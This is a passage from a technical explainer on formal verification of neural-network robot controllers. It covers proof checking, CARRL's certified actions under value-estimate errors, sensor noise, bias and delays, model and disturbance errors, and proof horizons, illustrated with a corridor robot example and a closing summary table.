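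The corridor needs only one such list of multipliers. The claim is that the robot advances at every reading *s* of 1.3 metres or more, so a counterexample would have to satisfy *s* ≥ 1.3 and 2(*s* − 1) ≤ 0.5. Doubling the first condition gives 2*s* ≥ 2.6, and the second gives 2*s* ≤ 2.5, so no reading satisfies both. The multipliers 2 and 1 are therefore a complete proof, and a checker can confirm it without knowing how the verifier found them.

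Proofs for larger networks can be enormous. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of a proof from Marabou, the verifier used in the docking study, depends heavily on the number of case splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units.

The checker must also be reliable. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports that researchers have since built the first formally verified checker, but warns that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees have no equivalent. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes writing the multipliers as exact fractions, so that nobody has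 to trust the solver that produced them. A successful check applies only to the network in exact arithmetic, so rounding error in the deployed network must be bounded separately.

### Errors in the learned values

If every estimate is within α of the optimal Q-value, CARRL's limit on lost value grows by 2α, because the best action may be worth α more than its upper bound and the chosen action α less than its lower bound:

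$$\max_a Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,a_{\text{CARRL}})\;\le\;\max_a Q_u(\hat s,a)-Q_l(\hat s,a_{\text{CARRL}})+2\alpha$$

At a reading of 1.4 metres with ε = 0.1, the limit rises from 0.4 to 0.6 when α = 0.1. CARRL's choice does not change, as Everett and colleagues point out, because subtracting the same α from every lower bound preserves their order. But that choice can now be a mistake. The network values advancing at least 0.1 more than waiting throughout the error set, but the true difference could be 0.2 lower, which would make advancing 0.1 worse than waiting.

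Using a separate error bound α for each action can change which action is chosen. Suppose a robot estimates a value of 0.6 for advancing and 0.5 for waiting. If the estimate for advancing can be wrong by 0.2 and the estimate for waiting by only 0.02, the lower bounds on true value are 0.4 and 0.48, so the robot should wait.

In principle, a designer can calculate α from the Bellman error. If the largest gap between any estimate and its expected target is δ, every estimate is within δ/(1 − γ) of the optimal value. With γ = 0.95, a δ of 0.01 gives an α of 0.2, which adds 0.4 to the limit on loss. But finding δ requires the expected reward and next-state value for every state and action, including those that never occurred in training. CAR-DQN reduces the largest error in each batch of examples but does not limit the error elsewhere. A designer with a table of optimal values, like the one behind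 ACAS X, can measure the error at every entry, but the model and grid used to compute the table limit its accuracy.

Choosing the highest estimate also favours overestimates. If all 11 of the pedestrian robot's actions were worth 0.5 and the estimates had independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate would average about 0.66. The average error over all actions would not reveal this.

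#### States unlike the training data

Cautious actions can make the robot's value estimates less reliable. Everett and colleagues suggest that very conservative actions may take the robot into states far from those in training, which would partly explain its low rewards when the assumed error is large. In such states, the robot chooses its next action using estimates based on little data.

ReLU networks can be badly wrong in such states because they extrapolate linearly. The corridor network's Q-value for advancing is 8 when the obstacle is five metres away, although no run can earn more than 1. With ε = 0.1, the lower bound on this Q-value is 7.8, which is correct for the network's output but impossible as a total reward. A range check would catch this error, but not an estimate of 0.6 where the true value is 0.2.

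One remedy is to collect new training data while CARRL chooses the actions, then retrain the network and recompute the bounds. Another is to hand control to a simpler system, such as an emergency stop, when the state is outside the range seen in training. Neither gives a value for α, and Everett and colleagues leave open how to include unexplored states in a guarantee. Reachable sets avoid the problem because they use Q-values only to determine which action the network takes. Statistical guarantees avoid it by measuring the reward the controller earns.

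### Noise limits over a whole run

A limit of two standard deviations covers about 95 per cent of individual Gaussian readings, but the probability that it covers all of 100 independent readings is 0.9545¹⁰⁰, or just under 1 per cent. A trajectory proof requires every reading to fall within the limit, so it would almost never apply to a complete run of 100 readings.

To cover a whole run with 95 per cent probability, a designer can divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit equally among the readings. For 100 readings this gives a limit of 3.5 standard deviations, and for 1,000 it gives 4.1. The calculation is valid even if the errors depend on each other. In the corridor, with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, covering 100 readings raises ε from 0.1 to about 0.17 and reduces the guaranteed clearance from 0.85 to about 0.78 metres.

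These limits rely on the far tails of the Gaussian distribution, where real sensors often behave differently. If one reading in 100 is a large glitch, for example from a reflection, the chance that a run of 100 readings contains no glitches is only 37 per cent. Widening the limits by extra standard deviations does not help unless they then cover the size of the glitch.

The robot can compare its own readings to detect some errors that the certificate does not cover. If it waits between two readings and they differ by more than 0.2 metres, at least one must be wrong by more than 0.1 metres. But when the reading errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 metres, this test detects only about one in 19 of the pairs that contain such an error.

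#### Bias and correlated errors

A miscalibrated sensor can give readings that are always too high. If the corridor sensor adds 0.08 metres to every distance, an ε of 0.1 covers only 66 per cent of readings instead of 95. Averaging more readings does not remove this bias, and the robot cannot detect it from that sensor alone because every reading is shifted by the same amount. A second sensor or a known landmark can reveal it. Otherwise, ε has to include the largest possible calibration error as well as the noise.

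Correlation between errors can help or harm. Uniformly distributed errors of up to 0.1 metres make a robot at 1.2 metres wrongly advance 25 per cent of the time. Its chance of advancing at least once in ten steps is 94 per cent if the errors are independent, but 25 per cent if one error persists throughout.

Now suppose the robot takes three readings before each decision and follows the majority. The probability of a wrong advance falls to 16 per cent if the errors are independent but stays at 25 per cent if all three readings share the same error. A simulation with independent noise can therefore overstate or understate the risk.

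#### Dropouts and delays

Some distance sensors report their maximum range when they receive no echo. With such a sensor, the corridor robot would mistake a missing reading for a clear path. If the sensor instead marks the reading as missing, the controller can set ε to cover every possible distance. Advancing may then be worth nothing, while waiting is still worth 0.5, so CARRL waits.

A delayed reading gives the wrong current distance even if the sensor measured the earlier distance perfectly. Suppose the robot advances from 1.3 to 1.0 metres but then receives the old reading of 1.3. It advances again and ends up at 0.7 metres, closer than the supposed limit of 0.85. A designer can detect such delays with timestamps, and can either add to ε the greatest distance the robot or obstacle could have moved during the delay or include earlier states in the reachability analysis.

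#### Image changes outside a norm ball

In images, moving a white ball by one pixel can change some pixels by the full 255 brightness levels. A box large enough to include that change would also include almost every other possible image, so no useful certificate could cover it. Everett and colleagues' Pong defence instead lists the ball's possible positions. The same approach works for other changes that are simple to describe, such as a small camera rotation, but it cannot cover changes the designer did not think of, such as rain on the lens. Everett and colleagues list errors beyond norm balls as future work.

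### Errors in the model of the dynamics

If the robot's wheels carry it 0.35 metres per advance instead of 0.3, it can come within 0.8 metres of the obstacle, although according to the proof it stays more than 0.85 metres away. Two successive readings cannot reveal the discrepancy, because sensor errors alone could make them differ by up to 0.2 metres, but many readings taken together could.

Some systems amplify small model errors. If the dynamics multiply any deviation by 1.2 at each step, an unmodelled push of 0.02 metres per step produces a deviation of 0.52 metres after ten steps.

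The model can also leave out whole components. Rober (2025), in *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops*, notes that existing methods typically analyse a network that receives the full state and directly controls the system. Real robots often use separate programs to estimate the state and plan the route. An estimator combines old readings with new ones, so one bad reading can affect several later decisions.

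#### Between control steps

A discrete-time proof covers the system only at each control step. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian approach each other at a combined speed of 2 metres per second, and the controller acts once a second. In the model, they can be one metre apart at one step and one metre past each other at the next, so the proof can miss a collision halfway between the two steps.

Continuous-time tools such as DiffReach cover the motion between steps. A simpler remedy is to increase the required separation. Between two steps, the distance differs from its value at the nearer step by at most half a step's relative motion, so in this example a required separation of *d* becomes *d* + 1 metre.

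#### After the last step

A safety proof that covers a fixed number of steps can hold even if the robot violates the limit one step later. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.9 metres from an obstacle and starts 1.78 metres away. It passes a two-step proof because it moves to 1.48 and then 1.18 metres. At the third step, it can receive a high reading and advance to 0.88 metres, which violates the limit.

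Extending the horizon is difficult because the sets loosen over time. Rober describes CARV, a method that tightens the sets only where this helps prove the required limits. When needed, it bounds the state several steps ahead in a single calculation, with a cap on the number of steps to limit computation. In tests on systems without Q-networks, CARV verified a double integrator in 3 seconds, a ground robot in 9 and a quadrotor in 32. Partitioning the starting set took 21 and 540 seconds on the first two and failed on the quadrotor.

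A longer horizon extends the guarantee but doesn't remove its time limit. To remove the limit, a designer can prove that the reachable set stays within an earlier set, as in the corridor, or find a function like the one in the docking study. The robot can also compute a new proof before the old one expires, but it needs a safe fallback action in case the new proof fails.

### Disturbance limits from data

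Designers can estimate how wrong a model may be by comparing its predictions with recorded motion. The simplest method uses the largest error in *n* independent records as the limit. The chance that this limit covers less than a proportion *p* of future errors is at most *pⁿ*, so 299 records are enough for 95 per cent confidence that it covers at least 99 per cent of them. Covering every step of a 100-step run with 95 per cent probability requires about 99.95 per cent coverage per step, which takes about 6,000 records.

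This method assumes that future errors come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Errors recorded on a dry floor are of little use for predicting errors on a wet one. Switching from the ordinary Q-network to CARRL can also break the assumption, because CARRL may take the robot to places where the ordinary Q-network seldom went.

Another method assumes a limit on how quickly the model's error changes with the state. If the error changes by at most 0.2 metres per metre of distance and the designer has measured it every 0.1 metres, the error at any point between measurements is at most 0.01 metres larger than at the nearest measurement. This covers every state in the measured range without any assumption about probabilities, but the designer has to justify the 0.2 limit. Estimating it from the same data could miss a sudden change in the error, such as at the edge of a carpet. Both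 methods also need an allowance for sensor error in the recordings.

One of Rober's 2024 papers addresses certifying safety from data collected online when the disturbances are unknown. Updating the assumed disturbance limit during operation can protect later decisions, but the proof is already invalid for any step in which a disturbance exceeded the old limit.

| Assumption | What can fail | Visible at run time? | Remedy |
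|---|---|---|---|
| The running network matches exact arithmetic | Action certificates near ties, or any claim about a maliciously built network | Rarely | Limits that cover the deployed arithmetic, or quantisation |
| The verifier has no bugs | Any claim it reports as proved | No | A proof checked by a separate, verified program |
| Learned values are within α of optimal | Limits on lost reward | Only when a value is impossible | Add 2α if α is known, or prove safety from the dynamics |
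| States resemble the training data | The estimate of α and the choice of a cautious action | Often, by comparison with the data | Retraining or a fallback controller |
| ε covers every random error | The action certificate at that step and the trajectory proof | Sometimes, from inconsistent readings | Set ε for the whole run |
| Sensors have no extra bias | Any proof that relies on ε | Only with a second reference | Calibration, or a larger ε |
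| Readings arrive and are current | Any proof that relies on ε | Yes, with missing-data flags and timestamps | Allow for missing data and movement during delays |
| A small norm ball contains all image errors | Action certificates | Sometimes | Model the specific image changes |
| The dynamics stay within their limits | Reachable sets | Large errors only, or small ones over many steps | Disturbance limits from data |
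| Nothing unsafe happens between steps | The safety proof | Often too late | Continuous-time sets, or a larger required separation |
| The horizon includes the danger | Safety after the last step | The expiry is visible, but the later danger may not be | A set the system never leaves, or a new proof before expiry |
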